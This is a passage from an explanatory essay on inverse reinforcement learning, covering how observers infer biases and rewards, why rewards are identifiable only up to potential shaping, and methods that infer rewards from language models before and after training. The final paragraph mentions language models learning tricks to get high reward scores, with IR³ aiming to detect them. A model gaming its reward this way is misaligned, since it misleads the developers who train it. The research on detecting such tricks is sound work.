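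The result changes if the bias depends on what the user already believes. A user with confirmation bias is more likely to overlook a failure if they are confident that the option is good. The observer can test for this by making a favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will eventually give up on it, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start will keep choosing it. For any chance of error the observer will accept, however small, the proof gives a number of failures after which the user's next choice identifies the bias.

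The intervention works because the observer has already narrowed the possibilities to two users, one unbiased and one biased. They start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, and differ only in how they perceive failures. If the observer also allowed for a user who likes the option and doesn't care whether it succeeds, staying with it would no longer be evidence of bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the whole policy, and so already knows how the user would respond to the failures, but still can't tell why.

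*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also assumes a specific form of bias, in which people plan with a simplified picture of their situation because they don't pay attention to everything. It then finds the attention biases that make the observed actions most probable. It infers only these biases, so the rest of the model has to come from another source.

### When the planner is known

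Even an observer who knows the planner can't recover the reward exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes what remains uncertain if the agent is noisily rational and the observer knows how it discounts the future and where its actions lead. Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour can then differ only by what researchers call a potential. This is a score for each state, and each move earns the score of the new state minus the score of the old one. (With discounting, the new state's score counts for slightly less.)

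In the maze, if each cell's score is minus its distance from the exit, the change adds 1 to the reward for every step along a shortest path and subtracts 1 for every step back. The total added over a trip to the exit depends only on the starting cell, so the best route stays the same. But the new reward gives 0.99 for an ordinary correct step, so it looks a lot like R_π.

This makes no difference until the maze changes. If somebody builds a wall across the shortest path and the reward function still gives 0.99 for trying to go that way, an optimiser could push against the wall forever. Data from different environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if actions have sufficiently different effects in the environments the observer has seen, an inferred reward will also work in new ones, even if the observer can't identify the reward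 completely. Another approach is to assume the reward for one action, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this method.

Researchers come closest to knowing the planner when they study language models. Developers often train these models further with a reward that represents human ratings, so the training procedure acts as the planner. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) trains a reward model to score the toxicity of text, trains a language model on that reward, and then infers a reward from the language model's output. Researchers can then compare the inferred reward directly with the known one, which they cannot do with a human.

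*IR³* (2026) infers a reward by comparing a language model before and after such training. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained model and several from the original, and trains a network to identify the trained model's response. It assumes that training makes a response more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward. So if training raises one response's probability from 1% to 4% and leaves another's at 2%, the first response's reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4.

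This calculation needs both the original model and the assumption about how training changed it. The inferred reward is also higher for whatever behaviour the training made more common, including any trick the model learned for getting a high score. That is useful in *IR³*, which aims to detect such tricks, but somebody still has to decide which of the rewarded behaviours the developers wanted.
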